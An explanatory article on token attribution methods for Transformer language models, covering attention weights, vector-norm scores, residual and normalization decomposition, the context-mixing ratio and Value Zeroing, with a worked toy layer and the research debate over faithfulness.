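# Token attribution in Transformers: how context-mixing scores are computed and how they are tested

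## How a Transformer layer combines tokens, and what an attribution score measures

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation. The network takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces every vector with a new one that depends partly on the vectors of the other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation. Context mixing is the flow of information from other tokens into that representation.

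Token attribution methods are meant to quantify this process by scoring how much each token contributed to another token's representation or to the model's output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that people commonly use these methods to debug a model's failures and find biases in its predictions.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) compares about ten attribution scores on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne." The verb is hidden, and a model must choose between "do" and "does". The correct choice depends on the plural "pictures", although "Martha" is closer to the gap. Models usually choose correctly, and an attribution score should help show whether they relied on "pictures" to do so. The scores often identified different words as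 important. Much of that disagreement arises because they take different parts of a layer into account.

### One encoder layer, step by step

A layer starts with one vector $x_i$ for each token $i$. In the first layer, $x_i$ is the sum of a learned vector for the token and a vector for its position. The position vector provides the only information about word order in the original design.

The layer first computes three further vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value:

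$$q_i = x_iW_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = x_iW_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = x_iW_V + b_V$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$, and they are the same for every token. To update token $i$, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $j$, including its own. A function called softmax turns these products into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

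The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $i$ on token $j$, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided the query-key dot products by $\sqrt{d_h}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. They suspected that large inputs would make the gradients of softmax too small to learn from.

The layer then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight: $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$. Queries and keys determine each token's weight, but its contribution to the sum also depends on its value vector. A token with a large weight can therefore contribute very little if its value vector has a small norm.

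A layer runs several copies of this calculation side by side, each with its own matrices. These copies are the attention heads. With a single head, the averaging would blur together information from different positions, and several heads reduce that problem. The smaller standard version of BERT, a model described below, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its representations have 768 numbers and each head works with vectors of 64, so every head $h$ needs an output matrix $W_O^h$ to bring its result back to full length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, folded that matrix into the value vector:

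$$f^h(x_j) = (x_jW_V^h + b_V^h)\,W_O^h$$

This is the transformed value vector of token $j$. With it, the output of attention for token $i$ becomes a plain weighted sum over tokens and heads:

$$a_i = \sum_j \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h\, f^h(x_j)$$

The rewriting is exact, apart from a constant vector that some implementations add. It matters for attribution because it gives each token its own part of $a_i$.

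The residual connection then adds the old representation back, giving $a_i + x_i$. Token $i$ now contributes to its own new representation in two ways, through the weight $\alpha_{ii}$ and through the residual. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, call the combined effect of these two contributions "preserving" and the effect of all the other tokens "mixing".

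Layer normalization then rescales the sum. For a vector $y$ with mean $m(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$ across its entries,

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Normalization looks like an obstacle to separating the tokens, but it is a mild one. If $y$ is a sum of pieces $y_j$, the mean of $y$ is the sum of their means. Each piece therefore contributes $(y_j - m(y_j))/s(y) \odot \gamma$, with only $\beta$ left over. The pieces still share the divisor $s(y)$, which depends on all of them together.

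The last component is the feed-forward network. Write $u_i = \mathrm{LN}(a_i + x_i)$ for the vector so far. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(u_i) = \phi(u_iW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2, \qquad \tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}(u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i))$$

and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the new representation, which the next layer takes as its input. The function $\phi$ works on each number separately. In the original Transformer it sets negative numbers to zero; BERT uses a smoother relative of it called GELU.

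The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so it brings in nothing from other tokens. It can still amplify or suppress what attention has just brought in, and in BERT it holds about two thirds of a layer's learned weights. Its output also can't be separated neatly into one contribution per token. Suppose one token contributes 3 to some entry and another contributes −2. Setting negatives to zero after adding gives 1, but doing so before adding gives 3. Arithmetic alone doesn't determine how to divide that 1 between the two tokens, so any score that covers the feed-forward network has to adopt a convention for the division or avoid dividing at all.

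### Encoders that fill gaps and decoders that continue text

The original Transformer had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Many later models keep only one of them.

BERT is an encoder. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it to recover a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens in a text, most of which they replaced with a placeholder, [MASK]. An output layer uses the final representation at each chosen position to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Attention runs in both directions, so the representation of [MASK] can draw on words before and after it.

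GPT-2 is a decoder. OpenAI trained it simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Such a model treats the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A decoder that predicts the next token must not use later tokens in the calculation. It therefore sets the softmax input for every later position to minus infinity, which makes $\alpha_{ij} = 0$ whenever $j$ comes after $i$. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT among the models that predict the next token.

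The difference affects which words a score can highlight. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the decisive word, "pictures", comes before the gap, so both kinds of model have access to it. In "Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums", another item that Mohebbi and colleagues use, the choice is between "this" and "these". The decisive word, "museums", comes after the gap, so a left-to-right decoder does not yet have access to it.

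Decoders usually arrange the layer differently too. Radford, Wu and colleagues moved layer normalization from the output of each block to its input in GPT-2 (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*), and Ferrando and colleagues report that modern models consistently do the same. With normalization at the input, the representation at the top of the stack, before any final normalization, is the starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added. Some models, including Llama 2, also use a simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. Formulas for BERT therefore need adapting for decoders. Mohebbi and colleagues evaluated their scores only on encoders, so a ranking of methods based on their experiments is at best a first guess about chat models.

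### A toy layer

A layer with one head, three tokens and two-number vectors is small enough to follow by hand, unlike a real one, but still shows where the methods differ. The target token, whose representation is to be explained, is [MASK]. The other two are "pictures" and the full stop.

| Token $j$ | Attention weight of [MASK] on $j$ | Transformed value vector $f(x_j)$ |
|---|---|---|
| "pictures" | 0.2 | (4, 0) |
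| full stop | 0.7 | (0.2, 0) |
| [MASK] | 0.1 | (0, 1) |

The residual vector, which is the old representation of [MASK], is (0, 2). Leaving out normalization and the feed-forward network, the output is

$$0.2\,(4,0) + 0.7\,(0.2,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + (0,2) = (0.94,\ 2.1)$$

The numbers are invented, but they follow a pattern that Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) found in BERT. The model tends to put large attention weights on full stops and commas, whose transformed value vectors are short.

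A token's contribution to this sum could mean its weight, the size of the vector it adds, or how much the output would change without it. The residual (0, 2) belongs to [MASK], so a score that includes it attributes much more of the result to [MASK] than a score based on attention alone.

### What enters a representation, what reaches the top, what changes the answer

Deciding what an attribution score should measure comes before choosing its formula. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the mixing of tokens within a single layer, the flow of information through all the layers, and the link between the resulting vectors and the model's prediction. A score can measure any one of these.

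A layer score measures how much the vector at position $j$ contributes to the vector at position $i$ within a single layer. Papers often call such scores "local". They make sense only for networks built from layers and positions, and *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) places them in a wider shift towards methods designed around the Transformer's components. The attention weight is the obvious choice of score because the model already computes it, but researchers dispute its value as an explanation.

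A layer score is hard to interpret because the vector at position $j$ soon contains information from other tokens as well as the word at position $j$. By the sixth layer, the vector at "Martha" may hold a good deal of information from "pictures", so a high score for "Martha" at that layer could mean that the information that "pictures" is plural passed through the vector at "Martha". Abnar and Zuidema (2020) start from this problem in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Information from different tokens becomes more mixed with each layer, so attention weights in the higher layers no longer refer to input words.

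Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found that tokens mix heavily. However, a learned linear transformation could still match most vectors to the words they started from, with less success in later layers. A layer score can therefore still be interpreted in terms of words, though less precisely in those later layers.

A whole-model, or "global", score deals with this by tracing contributions back to the input. It measures how much the word "pictures", as it entered the first layer, contributes to a final representation or to the output. Most methods compute it by combining the scores of all the layers, so any errors in those scores carry over into the result.

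A token can influence the final representation without affecting the answer. In the toy layer, "pictures" changes only the first coordinate of the output. If the rest of the model used only the second coordinate to choose between "do" and "does", "pictures" would not affect the choice. To find out what changes the answer, a method has to account for the output layer too, or alter the input and observe what happens.

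An attribution score must also be defined for a specific output. The probability of "do" depends on whether a verb fits the gap and on how "do" compares with every other word that would fit. The difference between the model's scores for "do" and "does" isolates subject-verb agreement better. Largely for this reason, Ferrando and colleagues describe contrastive methods, which explain why a model predicts one word instead of a specified alternative.

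Two scores can therefore disagree about "pictures" without either being wrong, if one describes a single layer and the other the output. Disagreement is evidence against a method only when both scores are meant to measure the same thing.

### Plausible scores and faithful scores

Suppose a method puts nearly all its weight on "pictures". This could be a success in two different senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For token scores, plausibility is how well the scores match what should matter according to people or linguistic rules, and faithfulness is how well they reflect what the model actually used.

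A score that highlights "pictures" is plausible because English grammar makes that word decisive, but it is faithful only if the model uses that word. A model that prefers "do" to "does" whenever "not" follows, whatever the subject, would get this sentence right without using "pictures". For that model, a faithful score would highlight "not" instead of "pictures", and a reader might well reject it as a poor explanation.

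Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their main example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reasoned. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it gives the judge, whose decision has legal consequences, a reason to trust a process that did not take place. An explanation that looked like nonsense would at least have made the judge suspicious.

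Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions also doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

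Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an interpretation is faithful by looking at it, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and correct answers reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do. By this strict standard, a test of whether a score identifies the grammatically decisive word measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, however carefully researchers choose the sentences. Such a test provides evidence about the model only if we assume that a model which answers correctly does so by using that word.

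Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass tests of faithfulness completely. An interpretation approximates the model and loses information, so anyone looking for a counterexample will eventually find one. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and ask whether that is enough for the intended use.

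## Scores from attention weights and vector norms

To see which words a model relied on, researchers usually began by drawing its attention weights as a heat map over the text. In the toy layer, the full stop would have the heaviest shading, with 70 percent of the weight, and "pictures" would get 20 percent. Two papers from 2019 dispute whether such a map explains a prediction. Both use models simpler than a Transformer, but most of their arguments also apply to Transformers.

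### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a BiLSTM. This is a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector $h_t$, called a hidden state, for each word $t$. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and a classifier turns the weighted sum into a prediction:

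$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

$\theta$ is learned during training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation with attention ranged across the datasets from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. On nearly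 all the datasets, gradients and leave-one-out correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention.

The low correlations are unlikely to be just noise, even though most words in a long text hardly matter and their ranking is arbitrary. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, although the texts contained just as many unimportant words. They suspect that the BiLSTM's hidden states lower the correlation. Its vector at "waste" can hold information from the whole review, so a large weight on that vector is not necessarily a large weight on the word itself. Vectors in Transformer layers above the first can also hold information from other words, so their attention weights have the same problem.

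Jain and Wallace also argued that different weights should lead to different predictions. To test this, they changed only the attention weights in trained models, keeping the hidden states fixed. First they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In many cases the output barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on one or two words. For one negative film review, the trained weights highlighted "waste", but another set that highlighted "was" gave practically the same prediction. They concluded that a heat map of either set would be misleading, because the two words can't both be the main reason for the output.

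The exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, for whom changing the attention weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace think a few words in these patients' notes are such strong signals that the model's prediction depends on them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for every text, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce them. They also had a great deal of freedom in choosing them. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and the model reduces all of those vectors to a single number, so many different weightings will give nearly the same result.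 Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own, using the two-class tasks and BiLSTMs. In the first, they froze the attention weights so that every word counted equally, and retrained the model. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data. If a model does just as well without learned attention, altering the weights should have little effect, so they dropped both news datasets from the later tests.

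Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same model with eight random seeds to measure how much its attention weights vary when only the seed changes. The weights varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive. For short film-review sentences, the weights stayed much the same.

The third test transferred attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes data, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with weights from the trained BiLSTM, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights for all words. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the BiLSTM itself relied on those words, since any good list of diabetes-related terms would also help the simpler network.

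Finally they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. For each text the training objective was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. The first term measures the difference between their predictions and the second the difference between their attention weights, so minimising the objective keeps the predictions close and pushes the weights apart. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second aim counts. This imposes the condition that Jain and Wallace had left out, because a single set of parameters now has to produce the alternative weights for every text. The training still succeeded. On the long film reviews, a new model scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902, with an average distance between the weights of 0.405 on a scale that ends at about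 0.69. Pushing the weights this far apart cost more accuracy in imitation than the text-by-text search had suggested, but it was possible on all four remaining datasets. The alternative weights were usually poor guides for the simpler network, however. On the long film reviews, weights from a more strongly altered model gave it an F1 of 0.700, compared with 0.905 for the original ones.

The two sides end up fairly close on faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Their defense is mainly that attention can provide plausible explanations and that researchers can test how useful it is for a given model and dataset. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not the ground truth, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

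*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should prefer attention when other methods exist for that purpose. This objection is hard to answer when the goal is to explain outputs. Even so, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, did not expect the debate to end soon.

A layer score measures only what enters one representation at one layer. Attention weights are better suited to this narrower purpose, because each token's contribution to the attention output is the product of its attention weight and the vector that the weight multiplies.

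### Measuring the vector as well as the weight

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the product of the two. Folding the output matrix into the value vectors turns attention output into a plain sum in which each token has its own term. The token's score is the norm, or length, of that term. For a whole layer, the heads' vectors are summed before the norm is taken:

$$n_{ij} = \Big\| \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h\, f^h(x_j) \Big\|$$

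If two heads add opposite vectors from the same token, those vectors cancel out and the token gets a low score.

In the toy layer, "pictures" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4, so it scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The full stop scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and [MASK] scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing by the total of 1.04 gives "pictures" a share of 77 percent, up from 20 percent by weight alone. The layer's computation is the same in both cases. The share rises because the full stop has most of the weight but a vector of length only 0.2.

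The norm doesn't depend on a vector's direction, so a long vector gets a high score even if other tokens' vectors cancel most of it. A later method called ALTI was designed to correct this.

The norm matters more when the transformed vectors differ more in length. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in the 12-layer BERT-base on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22 percent of the mean. In the head with the most variation, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

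BERT places a separator token at the end of each passage, and many heads give it very large weights. Earlier researchers found that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions, and suggested that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector, compared with −0.25 for full stops and commas and −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator's vector therefore tends to be shortest where its weight is largest. The two largely cancel, so the separator adds little to other representations. This supports the earlier suggestion and explains how a head can have little effect even though its weights must add up to one.

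Common words tend to have shorter transformed vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency, with the most common first, and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and the length of its vector, but only 0.06 between rank and attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore reduces the influence of words such as "the" mainly through the value vectors, which a heat map of attention weights can't show.

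The norms were also tested on machine translation, where they can be checked against reference word alignments. In a German-to-English Transformer, each English word attends to the words of the German sentence, and the German word with the highest score is taken as its translation. In the best layer, the resulting alignments had an error rate of 29.8 percent with attention weights and 25.0 percent with norms. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 and 60.4 percent. Two dedicated word-alignment programs, fast_align and the older GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent. Much of the difference between weights and norms comes from the end-of-sentence token, which also attracts large weights but has a short vector.

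The choices of layer and time step mattered much more than the choice between weights and norms, though norms did better in each like-for-like comparison of layers. The best results came from the step at which the decoder takes in an English word, just before it predicts the next one. At the earlier step, which produces the English word, the best layer's error rate was 47.7 percent with weights and 41.4 percent with norms. Choosing the layer with the largest average norm gave the best alignments when the decoder takes in the word, but an error rate of 83.0 percent when it produces the word. Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason for this difference to future work. Agreement with a reference alignment shows that a score is plausible, but doesn't establish that the model used the high-scoring words to translate.

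### Adding the residual connection and normalization

Attention output is only part of the new representation, so in 2021 Kobayashi and colleagues extended the calculation to include the residual connection and the layer normalization that follows it.

The residual is easy to include, because the old representation $x_i$ belongs entirely to position $i$. Write $y = a_i + x_i$ for the sum that enters normalization, and group its terms by token:

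$$y = \sum_j y_j, \qquad y_j = \begin{cases} \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(x_j) & j \neq i \\[4pt] \sum_h \alpha_{ii}^h f^h(x_i) + x_i & j = i \end{cases}$$

Layer normalization keeps these terms separate, apart from the divisor $s(y)$ that they share. The score of token $j$ is now the norm of its normalized term:

$$g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

The vector $\beta$ belongs to no token, so the score leaves it out.

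The formula uses the value of $s(y)$ that the layer computed, so the decomposition is exact for that forward pass. It does not predict what would happen if a token were removed, because removing a token would change $s(y)$ and rescale all the other terms.

In the toy layer, adding the residual (0, 2) to the vector (0, 0.1) that [MASK] contributed through attention gives [MASK] a term of length 2.1. The vector from "pictures" still has length 0.8, but its share falls to 26 percent because the sum of the lengths grows from 1.04 to 3.04. Normalization happens to leave the shares in this example unchanged.

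| Token | Attention weight | Norm | Norm with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pictures" | 20% | 77% | 26% |
| full stop | 70% | 13% | 5% |
| [MASK] | 10% | 10% | 69% |

The residual reduces the shares of "pictures" and the full stop by the same proportion, so it can put [MASK] ahead of them but cannot change their order relative to each other. Normalization can change that order in a real model, because $\gamma$ multiplies the 768 entries by different amounts and so shortens some tokens' vectors more than others'.

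### The context-mixing ratio

Kobayashi and colleagues used this decomposition to ask how much of a new representation comes from the other tokens. They defined the context-mixing ratio of token $i$ as

$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i} g_y(y_j)\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j\neq i} g_y(y_j)\big\| + \big\|g_y(y_i)\big\|}$$

The numerator is the length of the other tokens' total contribution. The second term in the denominator is the length of the part of its own vector that position $i$ kept, through attention to itself and through the residual connection. A ratio of 50 percent means the two lengths are equal.

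They computed this ratio and four simpler versions of it, each of which covers fewer parts of the layer or uses weights instead of norms. The table gives the averages on the Wikipedia extracts for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT. The last column shows the results of the same formulas for the toy layer.

| What the ratio is based on | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | Toy layer |
|---|---|---|---|
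| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% | 90% |
| Norms of attention terms | 85.2% | 84.4% | 90% |
| Attention weights, with the residual counted as half | 48.6% | 47.9% | 45% |
| Norms, with the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% | 31% |
| Norms, with the residual and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% | 31% |

The 48.6 percent figure is half of 97.1 percent because it relies on Abnar and Zuidema's 2020 assumption that attention and the residual contribute equally. Under this assumption, no token could have a ratio above 50 percent. Measuring the vectors instead of assuming their proportions cuts the figure by more than half. The full ratio was also consistently low across 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, averaging 17.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

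Most of the drop comes from the residual vector, which is much longer than the attention output. Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why the attention output is short. First, heads assign much of their weight to tokens with short vectors, such as the separator. Second, the value and output matrices shrink their input, by an estimated average factor of 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. In the two-layer BERT-tiny, the matrices instead stretch their input by a factor of 1.86, and the ratio is much higher, at 37.3 percent. But the second reason doesn't apply to RoBERTa-base, whose matrices stretch their input by an estimated factor of 1.30 even though its ratio is lower than BERT-base's.

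Normalization causes the final drop from 22.3 to 18.8 percent. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this drop to $\gamma$, which seems to shrink the attention output more than the residual.

A low ratio makes sense given how BERT was trained. Most tokens in its training texts are visible and correct, and the model only has to reproduce them, which is easiest if their representations change little. A masked position has no word to preserve, and its ratio was higher in the middle and upper layers, at 19 to 30 percent compared with 15 to 20 percent overall. The low ratio may also help explain why researchers could replace many heads' learned attention patterns with uniform ones and lose almost no performance.

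The link with word frequency is less certain. In BERT-base the ratio tends to be lower for rarer words (a correlation of −0.54 with frequency rank), which suggests that the model preserves informative words and mixes more context into common ones. In the smaller BERT-mini, the correlation was reversed (+0.42).

Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object to the conclusion that BERT mostly preserves representations instead of mixing them. The residual at layer 8, for example, carries the output of layer 7, which contains information from the rest of the sentence, but the ratio counts all of it as the token's own. They argue that the residual therefore dominates the ratio and hides the mixing in earlier layers.

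A little mixing in each layer can add up to a great deal over the whole model. Suppose each of 12 layers kept 81.2 percent of the vector it received and took the remaining 18.8 percent from other tokens. After the last layer, only $0.812^{12}$, or about 8 percent, of the starting vector would be left. This is a rough illustration, since norms don't really multiply this way. Kobayashi and colleagues themselves describe BERT as mixing context little by little.

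Despite this objection, the ratio still measures how much one attention block adds to what it receives, but it doesn't measure how much context a representation contains. A score of 69 percent for the target token [MASK] in an upper layer could therefore include a large contribution from "pictures" that arrived several layers earlier. Someone who only wants to know which other tokens contributed at this layer can leave out the target's own score, but tracing a representation back to the input words requires combining the layers.

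### Adding the feed-forward block

The 2021 version stops before the layer's feed-forward network. Including that network requires a convention for dividing the output of the activation function $\phi$ among the tokens.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, divided the output of $\phi$ with Integrated Gradients. This method increases the input gradually from zero to its actual value and adds up each part's effect on the output along the way. Suppose token $j$ contributes $c_j$ to one entry, and $c = \sum_j c_j$ is the total. With $\phi(0) = 0$, which holds for the functions in BERT and GPT-2, the share of token $j$ is

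$$c_j \int_0^1 \phi'(tc)\,dt = c_j\,\frac{\phi(c)}{c}$$

Each token's contribution to that entry is multiplied by $\phi(c)/c$, so the results add up to exactly $\phi(c)$. For example, if $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero and two tokens contribute 3 and −2, the total is 1, the factor is 1, and both contributions stay the same. If they contribute 3 and −4, the total is −1, the output is 0, and both tokens get nothing. The network's learned biases also receive a share, as if they were another token.

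Because the factor differs from entry to entry, the network can change each token's share without moving information between positions. Tokens that contribute mainly to entries with a large factor gain influence relative to tokens that contribute mainly to entries with a small factor.

The same methods decompose the rest of the layer. The second matrix $W_2$ distributes over the sum. The second residual connection carries a vector that is already a mixture of tokens, so it adds back each token's term from the attention block. The second normalization splits in the same way as the first.

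Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to 11 masked models of the BERT and RoBERTa families and to two causal models (decoders that read only from left to right), GPT-2 and OPT, both in versions with fewer than 130 million parameters. For each text, they computed the scores for all pairs of tokens before and after a component, then calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two sets. The change due to the component is $1 - \rho$, which is zero if the order of the scores stays the same.

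Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network alone changed the scores by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The largest changes were in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2. The network often strengthened links between pieces of the same word or between words that form a phrase or a name. For example, it increased the contribution of "rather" to "than" in GPT-2's third layer, and in BERT's last layer it increased the contribution of "Tokyo" to the gap in "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]". The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive, because one of the researchers categorized the 50 most strengthened pairs in each layer by hand. In BERT, the correlation with a standard measure of co-occurrence was at most 0.14, so the pattern does not simply reflect how often words occur together.

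Much of this change disappears before the next layer. In most layers of BERT and GPT-2, the residual vector that bypasses the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding it moves the proportions back towards their earlier values. Normalization then removes more of the change, because the feed-forward output has unusually large values in a few entries and $\gamma$ tends to be small for those entries. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1 percent of entries with the smallest $\gamma$, the change due to the feed-forward network shrank to less than half its size in BERT (0.09) and to almost nothing in GPT-2 (0.02).

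This suggests that a score that omits the feed-forward block may lose less than one would expect, given that the block holds two thirds of a layer's weights. However, the correlation is computed over all pairs of tokens in a text, so a large change to a single pair would barely affect it, and the pair that matters for subject-verb agreement is "pictures" and [MASK].

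## Value Zeroing: removing one token's value vector

To include the feed-forward network, the norm-based score of 2023 needs a rule for dividing the network's output among the tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced Value Zeroing, a score that avoids this division by running the layer a second time without one token's contribution and measuring how much the output changes.

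### The procedure

A normal pass through the model supplies the input vectors and the output vectors of every layer. Scoring the contribution of token $j$ to target $i$ in one layer then takes four steps:

1. Set the value vector $v_j^h$ to zero in every head $h$. Keep all queries, keys and attention weights, and the value vectors of the other tokens.
2. Run the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, the normalization and the feed-forward network. The target now has an alternative output, $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$.
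3. Take the cosine distance between this output and the original one:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\cdot \tilde{x}_i}{\|\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\|\,\|\tilde{x}_i\|}$$

4. Repeat this for every pair of tokens, and divide each row of the resulting matrix by its sum.

The distance is 0 if the two outputs point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

Each layer is run on its original inputs, so a change in one layer never reaches the next. Within a layer, zeroing $v_j$ affects every target, so a single run fills a whole column of the matrix. A text of $n$ tokens needs $n$ runs of each layer, which take about as much compute as $n$ extra passes through the model. For 20 tokens and 12 layers, that is 240 single-layer runs for 4,800 scores. The extra compute is trivial for a sentence but considerable for a prompt of several thousand tokens, whereas norms can be computed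 from the vectors of one pass. In a decoder, a token's representation doesn't depend on later tokens, so the last generation step is enough to score all the earlier ones. Inseq, an open-source library of attribution methods, uses this shortcut.

Step 1 changes the attention output by exactly one term:

$$a_i^{\neg j} = a_i - \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(x_j)$$

This is the same vector whose length Kobayashi and colleagues measured in 2020. Value Zeroing measures how removing it changes the layer's output, after normalization has recomputed its divisor and the feed-forward network has processed the altered sum.

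Value Zeroing therefore includes the effect of the feed-forward network without decomposing it. In the earlier example, contributions of 3 and −2 gave an entry of 1. Running the layer without the first token would give 0, and running it without the second would give 3. Subtracting these results from the original entry gives 1 and −2, which don't add up to the entry's value of 1. So unlike the terms of a decomposition, Value Zeroing scores are not parts of the new representation, even though each normalized row adds up to one.

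### The toy layer again

The original output for [MASK] in the toy layer is (0.94, 2.1). The table shows how this output changes when we set each value vector to zero, one at a time. The table also gives the shares under norms with the residual for comparison.

| Zeroed token | New output | Cosine distance | Share | Share under norms with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pictures" | (0.14, 2.1) | 0.0621 | 97% | 26% |
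| full stop | (0.80, 2.1) | 0.0016 | 2.5% | 5% |
| [MASK] | (0.94, 2.0) | 0.0002 | 0.3% | 69% |

Most of the difference comes from the residual vector (0, 2), which is present in every row. Zeroing the value vector of [MASK] removes only the (0, 0.1) that [MASK] contributes by attending to itself. If the procedure also removed the residual, the output would be (0.94, 0), the distance would be 0.59, and [MASK]'s share would be about 90 percent.

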